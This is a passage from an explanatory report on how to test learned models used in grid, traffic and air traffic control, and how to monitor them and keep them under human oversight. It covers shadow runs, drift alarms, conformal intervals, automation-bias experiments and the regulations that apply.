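### Scoring the decision

None of the tests so far measures what an error would cost. To measure this, engineers can run the whole process, including the optimiser and any later corrections, on cases that were not used to build the model. They calculate the true cost of the resulting plan with the reference solver or past outcomes, and compare it with the cost of the best plan and of the existing method's plan. The difference from the best plan's cost is the regret. Engineers should report the average regret alongside the worst cases and the number of broken limits, because a plan that breaks limits can have a low calculated cost.

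NESO's reserve models show why one number isn't enough to judge a model. The existing method sets reserve levels twice a year, when the clocks change, while the learned models adjust them using current data and short-term forecasts. NESO reports that the learned models recommended 380 megawatts less upward reserve, which covers shortages, and followed its chosen level of risk more closely. In its progress report, NESO does not say how often the smaller reserve would have fallen short.

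Suppose each megawatt of reserve costs £100 a day. Holding 380 megawatts less would save £3.8 million over 100 days. If the reduction also led to two more shortfalls in that time, it would be worthwhile only if each cost less than £1.9 million. A test that measured only the saving could favour a model whose lower reserve increased the risk of a shortfall.

A decision test depends on the costs that engineers assign to each outcome, so they should repeat it with a range of plausible costs. The test also requires a reliable way to work out what would have happened under a different decision, which is harder for traffic than for a power line.

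### Running beside the existing method

In shadow operation, the model receives live data and makes recommendations, but the existing method stays in control. This tests how the model handles real delays and failed sensors, and whether it finishes its calculations in time. A model that is too slow can fail a real-time test. Project Bluebird's AI agents failed their first exams for trainee air traffic controllers, and the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the instructor. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS attributes the failure to a lack of processing power, not to the agents' method.

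NESO announced in *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* that its new reserve-setting tool would have a shadow run beside the existing tool for "up to a year" before entering daily use. In the same announcement, it initially estimated that the new tool would reduce the reserve by 300 megawatts. Both this estimate and the later figure of 380 megawatts predate the shadow run. The project's web page, *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*, lists the project as complete in March 2024 but gives no result from the run.

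The project showed how hard it can be to get feedback from the people who will use a model. Control room engineers worked shifts and were often too busy for meetings, so NESO relied on an engineer who had moved to an office team but still worked one control room shift a week. This engineer could collect comments from every shift.

The learned speed-limit policy near Nashville also ran on live data before it controlled the signs. Project Bluebird aims to run the world's first live shadow trial of an airspace sector, according to *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026).

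The length of a shadow run determines which events it is likely to include. If severe storms arrive at random about once a year, a one-year run has a 63% chance of including at least one. For storms that come once a decade, the chance is about 10%. Engineers can partly make up for missing storms by replaying past ones through the same live system.

Shadow operation gives clearer evidence for some decisions than for others. Demand does not depend on how much reserve an operator holds, so NESO can check afterwards whether a recommended reserve would have been enough. But a real aircraft follows the human controller's instructions, so its flight does not show how it would have responded to the AI agent's. According to Aerospace America, the agent in Project Bluebird's planned trials will direct simulated aircraft in the twin, and the team will compare the agent's performance with that of the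 human controllers. The result will depend partly on how accurately the twin predicts the aircraft's response.

### Ranking the tests

This table ranks the tests by how directly they can reveal a harmful wrong decision. The order is a judgement and would differ between systems. For example, shadow operation might come first for a model that depends on unreliable sensors.

| Rank | Test | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
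|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scoring decisions on withheld events and layouts | Costly choices in difficult conditions | Conditions nobody included, faults in live data |
| 2 | Shadow operation | Late or missing data, slow calculations, recent changes in the system | Rare events, responses to the model's own actions |
| 3 | Worst-case verification | Broken limits anywhere in a defined range | Problems outside the range, errors in the equations |
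| 4 | Measuring prediction error on withheld periods, events and layouts | Poor accuracy in unfamiliar conditions | Whether the error changes a decision |
| 5 | Metamorphic testing | Faults that make the answer depend on how the data are written | Answers that are consistently wrong |
| 6 | Measuring average error on a random test set | Memorised examples, failed training | Distribution shift, rare failures |

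The best order for running the tests differs from their ranking, because some low-ranked tests take little work. Once engineers have confirmed that a set of relations is valid, a metamorphic test needs only a few more runs of the model. It could expose a numbering bug in an afternoon, before anyone starts a year-long shadow run.

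## Which safeguards catch errors while the model is running?

Tests before use cannot cover every storm, line failure or faulty meter, so operators also need checks that run alongside the model. A check helps only if it flags an error while there is still time to change the decision, and if the operator has something better to use than the model's output.

### Checking outputs against physical limits

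The simplest safeguard compares each output with limits the system must obey, such as line ratings and voltage bands. It needs a correct list of limits and a trusted way to calculate the quantities they apply to. On a power grid, this calculation can take a fraction of a second, so it can run before any setting reaches a generator. Software can then reject a plan that breaks a limit or change it to the nearest settings that satisfy every limit.

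On the three-point grid from the power-flow example, this check would catch the surrogate's plan that overloads line A–C. It would pass a plan of 80 megawatts from A and 70 from B, which stays within the limit but costs 4,400 an hour instead of 4,200. It would also pass an optimal plan for 150 megawatts of demand even if the town were about to need 170.

A limit check can miss violations if it relies on the surrogate it is checking. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, built a simulated twin of a nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. Before a new power setting goes to the reactor, a surrogate predicts the resulting pump flows and temperatures, and software changes the setting if it would break a limit. In one test, the software changed the setting to keep a heat exchanger below 890 kelvin (about 617°C). But the surrogate slightly underestimated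 the temperature, so the adjusted setting still broke the limit in the physics simulation. Lim and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to each limit.

### Comparing predictions with measurements

Comparing the model's predictions with measurements can catch errors that don't violate any limit. This check works only after the measurement of the predicted quantity arrives, which is too late to change the schedule in the case of a day-ahead demand forecast.

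Good forecasts also have errors, so monitoring software looks for errors that persist. One common method keeps a running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k).

Here e is actual demand minus the forecast, and k is an allowance for ordinary errors. An alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h. Suppose hourly errors have a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, k is 50 and h is 500. If the forecast becomes 150 megawatts too low on average, the alarm sounds after about 6 hours. If it becomes 50 megawatts too low, the alarm takes about 38 hours. With no bias, a false alarm sounds about every 39 days.

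These figures assume independent errors. Chen and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails for live data from a physical system, and that a threshold may become unsuitable after a model update. They add that errors may not grow until some time after conditions change.

Another method calculates how each new observation would change the model's parameters if the model were trained on it. If the changes are consistently in the same direction, the model no longer fits the data, and the affected parameters can help locate the problem.

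### Working out which part is at fault

In *Hidden Markov Inference Framework for Error Propagation Mitigation in Modular Digital Twins* (February 2026), Najafi and Mirzaei used a hidden Markov model to try to identify the cause of a twin's errors. This statistical model uses visible effects to infer a state that nobody can observe directly. It learns a typical pattern of errors for each state and the probability of moving from one state to another, then calculates the probability of each state at each moment.

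The twin is a toy simulation of a weight on a spring, with two position sensors. It has four possible states: normal operation, noisy sensors, changed physical behaviour, or a slowly growing sensor bias. The correction subtracts the average error of each state, weighted by the state's probability. For example, if there is a 25% chance of sensor bias, with an average error of 0.4, and a 75% chance of normal operation, with no error, the correction subtracts 0.1.

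Across 36 combinations of sensor settings, the correction reduced the error in the weight's predicted position by about 23–40%. The improvement would probably be smaller in live use, because the probabilities for each moment also drew on errors from later in the run, which a live twin would not yet have. Eight states also fitted the errors better than four.

In April, Najafi and Mirzaei added a planner that chooses among six actions, such as relying less on one sensor, refitting the model or doing nothing. The hidden Markov model labelled normal operation and sensor bias correctly more than 99% of the time. It recognised noisy sensors only 21% of the time and mislabelled most of the rest as normal.

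The planner allows for these mistakes by working with probabilities. Suppose the probability of noisy sensors is 10% and the probability of normal operation is 90%. A "normal" label lowers the 10% only to about 8%, because noisy sensors usually produce that label anyway. A "noisy" label raises it to at least 82%, because normal operation almost never produces one. These are averages over 1,000 simulated runs of 20 seconds:

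| Method | Reward | Time in normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with perfect labels | 99.4 | 99.5% |
| Planner with uncertain labels | 93.9 | 94.0% |
| Repair after the same fault label twice in a row | 81.6 | 87.2% |
| Rank the repairs afresh at each step | 72.9 | 81.2% |
| No repairs | 66.6 | 52.5% |

Planning with uncertain labels earned about 95% of the reward available with perfect ones. Doing nothing earned 67%, and the planner achieved 83% of the possible improvement over that baseline. The method that ranked repairs afresh kept the system normal most of the time but earned little more than doing nothing, because it repeatedly made needless repairs.

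This is a small simulated example, and Najafi and Mirzaei used their judgement to set the rewards and the repairs' chances of success. Repairs took effect at once, and unnecessary ones could not disturb the system. On a real grid, refitting a correct model or ignoring a good sensor could cause a new error.

### Updating a twin after a shock

A twin can also use measurements to correct its own model. Lim and colleagues tested this on a physics simulation of the reactor because nobody has built one with this design. They simulated a power failure in the steam generator, which changed the temperature of the salt returning to the heat exchanger.

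The original twin could not detect the shock because it measured only the reactor core's power, which the control system kept at its target. The team added a measurement of flow through the secondary pump and retrained the surrogate on simulations that included similar temperature changes. During the test, the twin ran 25 slightly different versions of the surrogate. Once an hour, it compared them with the measurements and adjusted the estimated state and six of the surrogate's parameters to improve the fit.

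The updated surrogate followed the change in pump flow, which a surrogate without updates could not detect. This led the limit check to choose a different power setting at hour 13. But the heat exchanger had already exceeded its temperature limit when the shock arrived at about hour 12.5. It exceeded the limit again later because even the updated surrogate underestimated temperatures under the new conditions. Noise from the updates also made the twin overestimate wear on the primary pump, which had no measurement of its own.

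The experiment shows that a single extra measurement can make a large difference. It is weaker evidence that updating can handle unexpected shocks, because the team knew which kind of shock to prepare for.

### When an update makes the model worse

Suppose a line is carrying its limit of 100 megawatts and the twin correctly predicts 100, but a faulty meter reads 90. The difference is evidence that something is wrong. If the twin updates its model to match the meter, it will predict 90, the difference will disappear and no alarm will sound. An operator may then send another 10 megawatts down the line and overload it. A second meter, or a check that the flows into and out of a substation balance, could reveal the fault before the update.

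Chen and colleagues describe a safer way to update the model using two copies. The live copy guides decisions while the idle copy learns from new data. The idle copy takes over only after it passes tests on fresh measurements. This can keep a bad update from reaching the equipment, but a copy trained on data from a faulty meter will also pass a test that relies on that meter.

Updating on recent data can also erase what a neural network learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A demand model that keeps learning through a mild autumn may get worse at forecasting demand in severe cold. Changing only a small share of the parameters reduces this risk, and engineers can test every update on stored data from past cold spells.

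Updating a model is hardest during extreme events, when operators most need the updates. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) explains that relevant data are scarce during these events, the true values may arrive late, and rapid updates can make a demand model unstable.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A check on the inputs can raise an alarm before anyone uses the prediction. The check needs a summary of the training data, but not the true outcome.

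Checking that each input lies within its past range can miss new combinations of inputs. For example, the records may include severe cold and Christmas weekends, but no severely cold Christmas weekend like the one during Winter Storm Elliott. Some detectors therefore compare whole windows of recent data with the training data. According to Chen and colleagues, these detectors can require a lot of data and react slowly when conditions change in small steps. Checking only inputs also misses concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and outputs changes, for example because of new solar panels.

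Detecting a shift does not show how much harm it will do. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks affected by COVID-19. Standard detectors found a shift in all eight, but the strength of the signal was only weakly correlated with the fall in coverage (at most 0.19). A model's reliance on its most influential input was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.83 in the supply-chain tasks and 0.85 across 16 tasks in nine fields. Engineers can calculate this reliance before deploying a model, although 16 tasks are too few to establish how well it predicts the fall in coverage elsewhere.

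### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose conditions differ from the training data in 1% of hours. A detector flags 95% of those hours, but it also flags 5% of ordinary hours. These are the results for 10,000 hours:

| Conditions | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (about 16%) are real. Under the cost-loss rule, responding to an alarm is worthwhile only if the response costs less than 16% of the loss it would prevent when the alarm is real. Running the reference solver on one case may meet that test, but switching off a learned controller for a day may not.

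If the detector flagged only 0.5% of ordinary hours and still caught 95% of shifts, about 66% of its alarms would be real. But a stricter threshold usually misses more shifts. Another option is to wait for three flagged hours in a row before raising an alarm. If false alarms were independent, this would happen by chance in one ordinary hour in 8,000. But unusual weather lasts for hours, so false alarms tend to cluster. Waiting also delays every real alarm by at least two hours.

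### Conformal prediction and its main assumption

A prediction interval can also act as a warning, because an operator can reject a forecast whose interval is too wide for the decision. Conformal prediction, the method behind the intervals for power outages, can produce intervals for the output of any model.

1. Train the model, and keep some records out of training for calibration. Suppose there are 99 hours of demand.
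2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each of those hours.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is the number of calibration records and 1 − α is the intended coverage. With 99 records and 90% coverage, this is the 90th error.
4. Add this error to each new prediction and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval. If the error is 800 megawatts and the forecast is 50,000, the interval runs from 49,200 to 50,800.

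The guarantee depends on the new hour being exchangeable with the calibration hours, which means every ordering of the 100 hours is equally likely. The new hour's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90, even if the model is inaccurate.

Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the calibration hours were mild and the new hour falls in a heat wave, the new hour's error is more likely to be near the top of the list. This is why the outage intervals failed in tropical cyclones.

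Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. For example, they trained models of a power plant's output on the coolest 75% of hours and tested them on the hottest 25%. The results are averages for three conformal methods. Moderate shift means the test conditions overlap with the training conditions, and severe shift means the training data included few or no examples of the test conditions.

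| How the method sets the interval's width | Coverage, familiar conditions | Coverage, moderate shift | Coverage, severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Adjusts upper and lower limits learned from data | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Scales with the model's own estimate of uncertainty | 96% | 94% | 75% |

The last method kept more coverage partly by giving very wide intervals. Under severe shift, their average width was 67% of the full range of outcomes. Intervals that wide would be little help in deciding how many power plants to start.

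The other two methods used models made of decision trees, which predict a constant value beyond the range of their training data. In one test, the buildings had more glass than any in training, and their average heating load was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. One of the tree models predicted 22.8, the value it had learned for the training buildings with the most glass. The intervals from both conformal methods contained the actual heating load for less than 5% of the test buildings, because the methods had been calibrated on familiar buildings, where errors were small.

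A weighted version gives more influence to calibration records that resemble the new case, and gives no usable interval if there are too few of them. Under severe shift, it gave no usable interval in 85% of cases on average. For the power plant, it gave none in 95% of cases, and 93% of the remaining intervals contained the true value. For concrete older than any in the training data, it gave usable intervals in only 3% of cases, and just 67% of those contained the true value. Giving no interval is right when no calibration records are similar, but the operator then needs another way to decide.

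### Intervals that adapt

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the intervals after each outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Here α is the intended share of misses, and miss(t) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A smaller α(t) gives a wider interval. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The changes balance at one miss for every nine successes, so coverage approaches 90% over the long run even if conditions change.

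The method reacts only after misses. If α(t) starts at 0.1, it would take 12 misses in a row to fall below zero, at which point the interval becomes infinitely wide. A larger γ makes the method react faster, but it also makes the width swing after chance misses. The long-run average miss rate can also hide a cluster of misses at the start of every storm if there are few misses in calm weather.

*Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) compared some proposed refinements on inflation, energy and financial data, and a "strongly adaptive" method gave the narrowest intervals. Economic data change more slowly than conditions on a grid in a storm, so the ranking may not hold there.

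Other methods adapt to the conditions of each forecast. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives more weight to past cases with similar conditions. Its prediction intervals were wider in the early morning and evening, and often narrower around midday. They contained the actual value close to the target 80% of the time at every hour, while the methods it was compared with were far from that target in the morning and evening. For twins that chain two models, *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) attributes errors to each model and adjusts for shifts in each one separately.

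### When the fallback fails

When a check rejects the model's output, the system needs a fallback, such as a reference solver, the last plan that passed the checks or a fixed safe setting. Switching to a fixed setting can be almost immediate, but a solver may be too slow when many cases need it at once. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases on a 300-bus grid, the solver could replace 1% of the surrogate's answers in about 23 minutes. If a heat wave made every answer doubtful, replacing them all would take 39 hours. The operator should therefore decide in advance which cases to solve first.

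A fallback solver can also fail, as re-solving sometimes did on the largest grid in ML-OPF-Bench, so the software that calls it has to check its answer too.

A fallback solver that nobody uses can go out of date. If engineers add a new power line to the surrogate's data but forget to add it to the solver's, they may discover the mistake only in an emergency. Running the solver regularly on a sample of ordinary cases would expose the mistake earlier and provide fresh checks on the surrogate.

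Switching models does not help if both rely on the same bad data, such as a wrong power factor on Bornholm or an error in the analysis that ECMWF's AI and physics-based forecasts both start from. When the data are in doubt, a fixed setting that needs less information may be safer. On the three-point grid, the operator could hold A at 60 megawatts and let B supply the rest. At a demand of 150 megawatts, this costs 600 an hour more than the best plan. But it needs no forecast or solver, and it keeps line A–C within its limit for any demand up to 180 megawatts, even if line A–B fails.

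## Can human operators catch the errors, and do the rules help them?

Software can switch to a safe setting by itself, but in many control rooms a human operator decides when to stop trusting a model. The operator is also the last check on errors that automatic safeguards miss.

### What an operator needs

To catch an error, an operator needs:

- time to examine the model's output before acting on it
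- a source of information that does not depend on the model
- the skill to judge which is right when the two disagree
- the authority to refuse the model's advice

An operator who lacks any one of these four will usually miss the error. If each is present 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four are present about 66% of the time.

Operators have the least time to check a model's decisions when it acts quickly. The learned speed-limit policy near Nashville makes 67 choices every 30 seconds, so nobody could review each one. Operators may also need to act quickly when a model only advises them. ERCOT says machine-learning tools can help its operators make faster decisions "during critical moments". But if an operator has two minutes to act and needs five to check a recommendation, they must either accept it unchecked or ignore it.

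*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, warns that operators who rely too much on AI may lose the ability to run equipment without it. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, adds that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

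Operators can have formal authority to overrule a model but face penalties that discourage them from using it. Suppose a company loses 10 units when an operator follows wrong advice and 1 unit when the operator rejects correct advice. The company should want the operator to refuse whenever the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. But suppose the operator faces a personal penalty of 10 for wrongly overruling the model and only 2 for following it into a mistake, because "the system recommended it" is a good excuse. The operator then has reason to refuse only when the chance of wrong advice exceeds 10/12, or about 83%.

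### When the display and the advice come from the same model

On the three-point grid from the power-flow example, line A–C can carry 80 megawatts. Suppose its true flow is 84, but a surrogate estimates 76. If the control-room screen shows the surrogate's estimate, the line looks safe, and the advice to do nothing looks right only because it is based on the same error.

A meter on the line would show overloads that the surrogate misses. Suppose the surrogate misses 50 in a year. If operators with a meter reading notice 80% of them, 10 go unnoticed. Operators who see only the surrogate's output might notice 10%, perhaps because a neighbouring utility phones, leaving 45 unnoticed.

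A second calculation won't reveal an error in the model's inputs, such as a wrong power factor on Bornholm, if it uses the same inputs. An explanation of the model's advice has a similar weakness if the model generates it from the same faulty estimate. CISA calls it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

### The blackout of August 2003

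The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows what can happen when operators do not know the actual state of the grid. It cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No learned model was involved. The joint US-Canadian task force found failures in conventional software, tree trimming, training and communication.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The operators did not know this, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was working normally. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines failed after touching trees. Neighbouring organisations phoned about problems, but the operators gave these calls too little weight because their screens showed nothing wrong.

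The regional coordinator should have provided a second view, but it had a separate problem with its state estimator, a program that calculates the condition of the grid from measurements and physical equations. The estimator had produced a poor result because it lacked the status of a failed line. An analyst corrected the data but forgot to switch the program's automatic runs back on. The estimator was not working properly again until just after 4 p.m., shortly before the failures began to spread rapidly at about 4:06.

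The operators had about an hour to act after the first of the three line failures, and they had the authority to cut demand. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. Most of FirstEnergy's control system was still collecting valid measurements, but the operators had no reason to look at them.

The task force recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation if they cut demand under approved guidelines. A later NERC standard, TOP-010, requires a separate monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed. A learned twin needs a similar monitor because a frozen estimate can look just like a stable grid.

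### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students with it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong and the researchers had told them the gauges were always reliable.

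Professional experience does not remove the effect. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator. The other instruments showed no fire, yet every pilot who received the message eventually shut down the engine. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there, so an investigator who relied on their memories would have concluded that they had checked the other instruments.

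A medical experiment shows how much experience can help. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays. They showed each radiologist a suggestion that supposedly came from AI, and made some suggestions wrong on purpose. These are the shares of X-rays the radiologists classified correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
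|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got most of those cases wrong. They also had the X-ray to check against, which is better independent evidence than a grid operator has when the screen shows only a model's estimates.

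Similar problems arise in air traffic control. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers with a tool that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the tool worked, the controllers did better and had a lower mental workload. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without the tool.

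Practice with failures can help operators catch errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with a computer's advice. Those who had seen the computer make a few wrong diagnoses in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Control rooms could plant errors in the model's output during their regular simulator training.

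None of these experiments took place on a live grid or railway. Errors are also much more frequent in a short experiment than with a good model in use, so the percentages do not apply directly to a control room.

### Why a better model gets less checking

Rare errors make it harder to stay alert. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's recommendations is wrong, and a thorough check takes five minutes. Operators would spend about 83 hours checking recommendations to find each error. If the model improved to one error in 10,000, they would spend about 830 hours. Operators can therefore reasonably check a reliable model less, as long as it stays reliable.

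Suppose a heat wave raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10. An operator who has come to check only one recommendation in 20 would, on average, go through 200 recommendations, or ten shifts, before finding an error, and about 20 of those recommendations would have been wrong. An operator warned that the weather was outside the range of the training data would know when to check more often.

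Operators can also reject too many correct recommendations. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An operator rejects 40 of the wrong ones but also 95 of the 950 correct ones. These rejections do more good than harm only if following a wrong recommendation is at least 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Demand planners have a similar problem when they change computer forecasts that were already good.

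### What researchers have tested with grid operators

There is less evidence from grid control. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pilot study at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The researchers tested a neural network that recommends actions operators could take to keep the grid within its limits if a single piece of equipment failed, an event known as a contingency.

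The pilot reports on one participant, who worked through scenarios in a grid simulator. The researchers measured:

- the time from the start of each problem to the carrying out of a plan
- how much the plan changed the grid, for example by switching equipment or moving generator output
- how far the grid was outside its operating limits
- mental workload, from a questionnaire and from variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to shrink as workload rises
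- trust in the tool, from a questionnaire about its reliability, accuracy and understandability

The pilot had only one participant, so the tool's effects can't be separated from that person's habits. The tool was also at an early stage, so the pilot's lasting value is its method. Wenskovitch and colleagues point out that a contingency can have several acceptable solutions, which makes it hard to say whether an operator was right to reject the advice. Scoring the state of the grid afterwards avoids choosing one correct answer.

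Trust scores need careful interpretation for the same reason. High trust is good only if the tool is reliable, so a later experiment should include wrong recommendations and count how many wrong and how many correct ones the operators reject.

Later work at the laboratory suggests that experts can add information. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) describes an algorithm, trained on data from the eastern United States grid, that gave its own decisions a confidence score of 85%. Researchers asked human experts to rate their confidence in the algorithm, and on average these ratings predicted aspects of its behaviour that its own scores could not. This supports keeping experts involved, but it does not show that an operator could make the same judgement in the few minutes before a line overloads.

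In Project Bluebird's air traffic control trials, qualified controllers judged how well the AI agents handled traffic, but nobody measured how often a controller responsible for the traffic would catch an agent's mistake.

### Who should have the final say?

NERC said in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations that human operators should have the final say. The paper is advisory, unlike NERC's mandatory reliability standards. According to a post on Energy Central, NERC's binding cybersecurity standards mostly predate generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit it.

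CISA's guidance of December 2025 is more specific about how to support the operator, though it is also voluntary. It recommends that operators:

- know the conditions in which a model can fail, and how its false alarms compare in number with real events
- use other sensors or safety thresholds to create points where a person can step in
- set thresholds in advance for going back to a method without AI
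- log the model's inputs and outputs, and label its actions so that nobody confuses them with a person's

The guidance treats systems that only recommend maintenance differently from systems that directly influence control. When a system directly influences control, according to the guidance, problems can get worse before operators notice them.

Critics object that an operator's final say is a formality if the operator lacks the time or evidence to question the system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system seem safe and shift blame away from those who chose it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the same danger in automated systems generally. The nearest human can take the blame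 for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Supporters can reply that the objection justifies giving operators time and evidence, not taking away their authority. An operator may know about a repair crew that is missing from the data, but can't act on that knowledge without the power to refuse. When decisions come too fast to review, the operator can have authority over the system instead of each action. Near Nashville, for example, fixed rules limit each choice of speed, and staff do not have to approve 134 choices a minute.

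The critics are right about approval under severe time pressure, and the reply to them holds only if the company ensures that operators can use their authority to refuse recommendations. A company can measure this in simulator training. If it plants 50 wrong recommendations and operators refuse 20, they stop 40% of those errors, and a safety case based on operators stopping nearly all of them is wrong. The company could repeat the test with an independent meter reading on the screen to see how much the extra evidence helps.

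### New York's reporting rule

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission voted to make utilities report on their use of AI twice a year. The order covers gas, water and electricity, according to Walton's *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (2026). The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes the order as one of the first of its kind in the United States. The first reports were due in 60 days, by about mid-November.

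Utilities must explain how they use AI and what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or a generative model. They already use AI for inspections, customer service and managing outages. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of this work had benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. Regulators' concerns include privacy and AI models that generate false information.

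An inventory helps because a regulator cannot ask about a model it does not know exists. After a blackout, investigators could use the reports to identify the models the utility was running. But an entry such as "outage prediction, machine learning" would not show how often the model is wrong, whether operators can check it in time or how often they overrule it. The commission would also need to ask for that information.

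### The EU's rules for safety components

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act's article on human oversight nearly meets operators' needs. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not set a minimum time for checking or explicitly require a source of information independent of the model.

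These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

Many existing systems may stay exempt for longer. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that a high-risk system in use before 2 December 2027 falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, or if a public authority uses it. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A learned twin may be retrained every year, so utilities will need to know whether new data alone can count as a significant design change.

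### Which models count as high-risk?

Whether the rules help operators depends largely on what "safety component" means. According to draft guidelines from the European Commission, a system in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure from causing or suffering physical harm. The organisation using it must also have official status as a "critical entity", so the same model could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

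The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Detects grid anomalies to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Analyses traffic but does not change how it is managed | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No |
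| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |

On this reading, a learned traffic-signal controller would be high-risk, but a demand forecast like the one that was too low before Winter Storm Elliott would not. A surrogate that only finds the cheapest generator settings would probably be exempt too, because the draft excludes systems that only optimise cost or performance. A surrogate that determines whether a line is safe is harder to classify.

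The Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead operators and traders and affect grid stability. It still excludes such forecasts because the link to harm is indirect. Yet most harmful errors in grid forecasts act indirectly, by changing which plants an operator starts or how much reserve an operator holds.

The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete, because it covers false alarms but not missed outages. It notes that a false warning does not create an outage and that the operator has other safety measures. But the students in the flight simulator missed far more events when they had an aid that failed to report them, so an operator who depends on outage warnings may be less prepared for an outage that comes without a warning.

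The draft partly relies on a human to check the model, but it exempts the model from the rules designed to make that check work. There is a case for the narrow definition that creates this exemption, because nearly every utility uses forecasts, and applying the full requirements to all of them could cost a lot and discourage useful improvements. Grid operators also have to follow separate reliability rules.

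The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) could still change. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### What incident records leave out

Public incident records do not appear to attribute any failure of a power grid, railway or air traffic network to a learned model's error. The nearest case is Winter Storm Elliott, but the official inquiry did not separate the harm done by poor demand forecasts from the harm done by plant failures.

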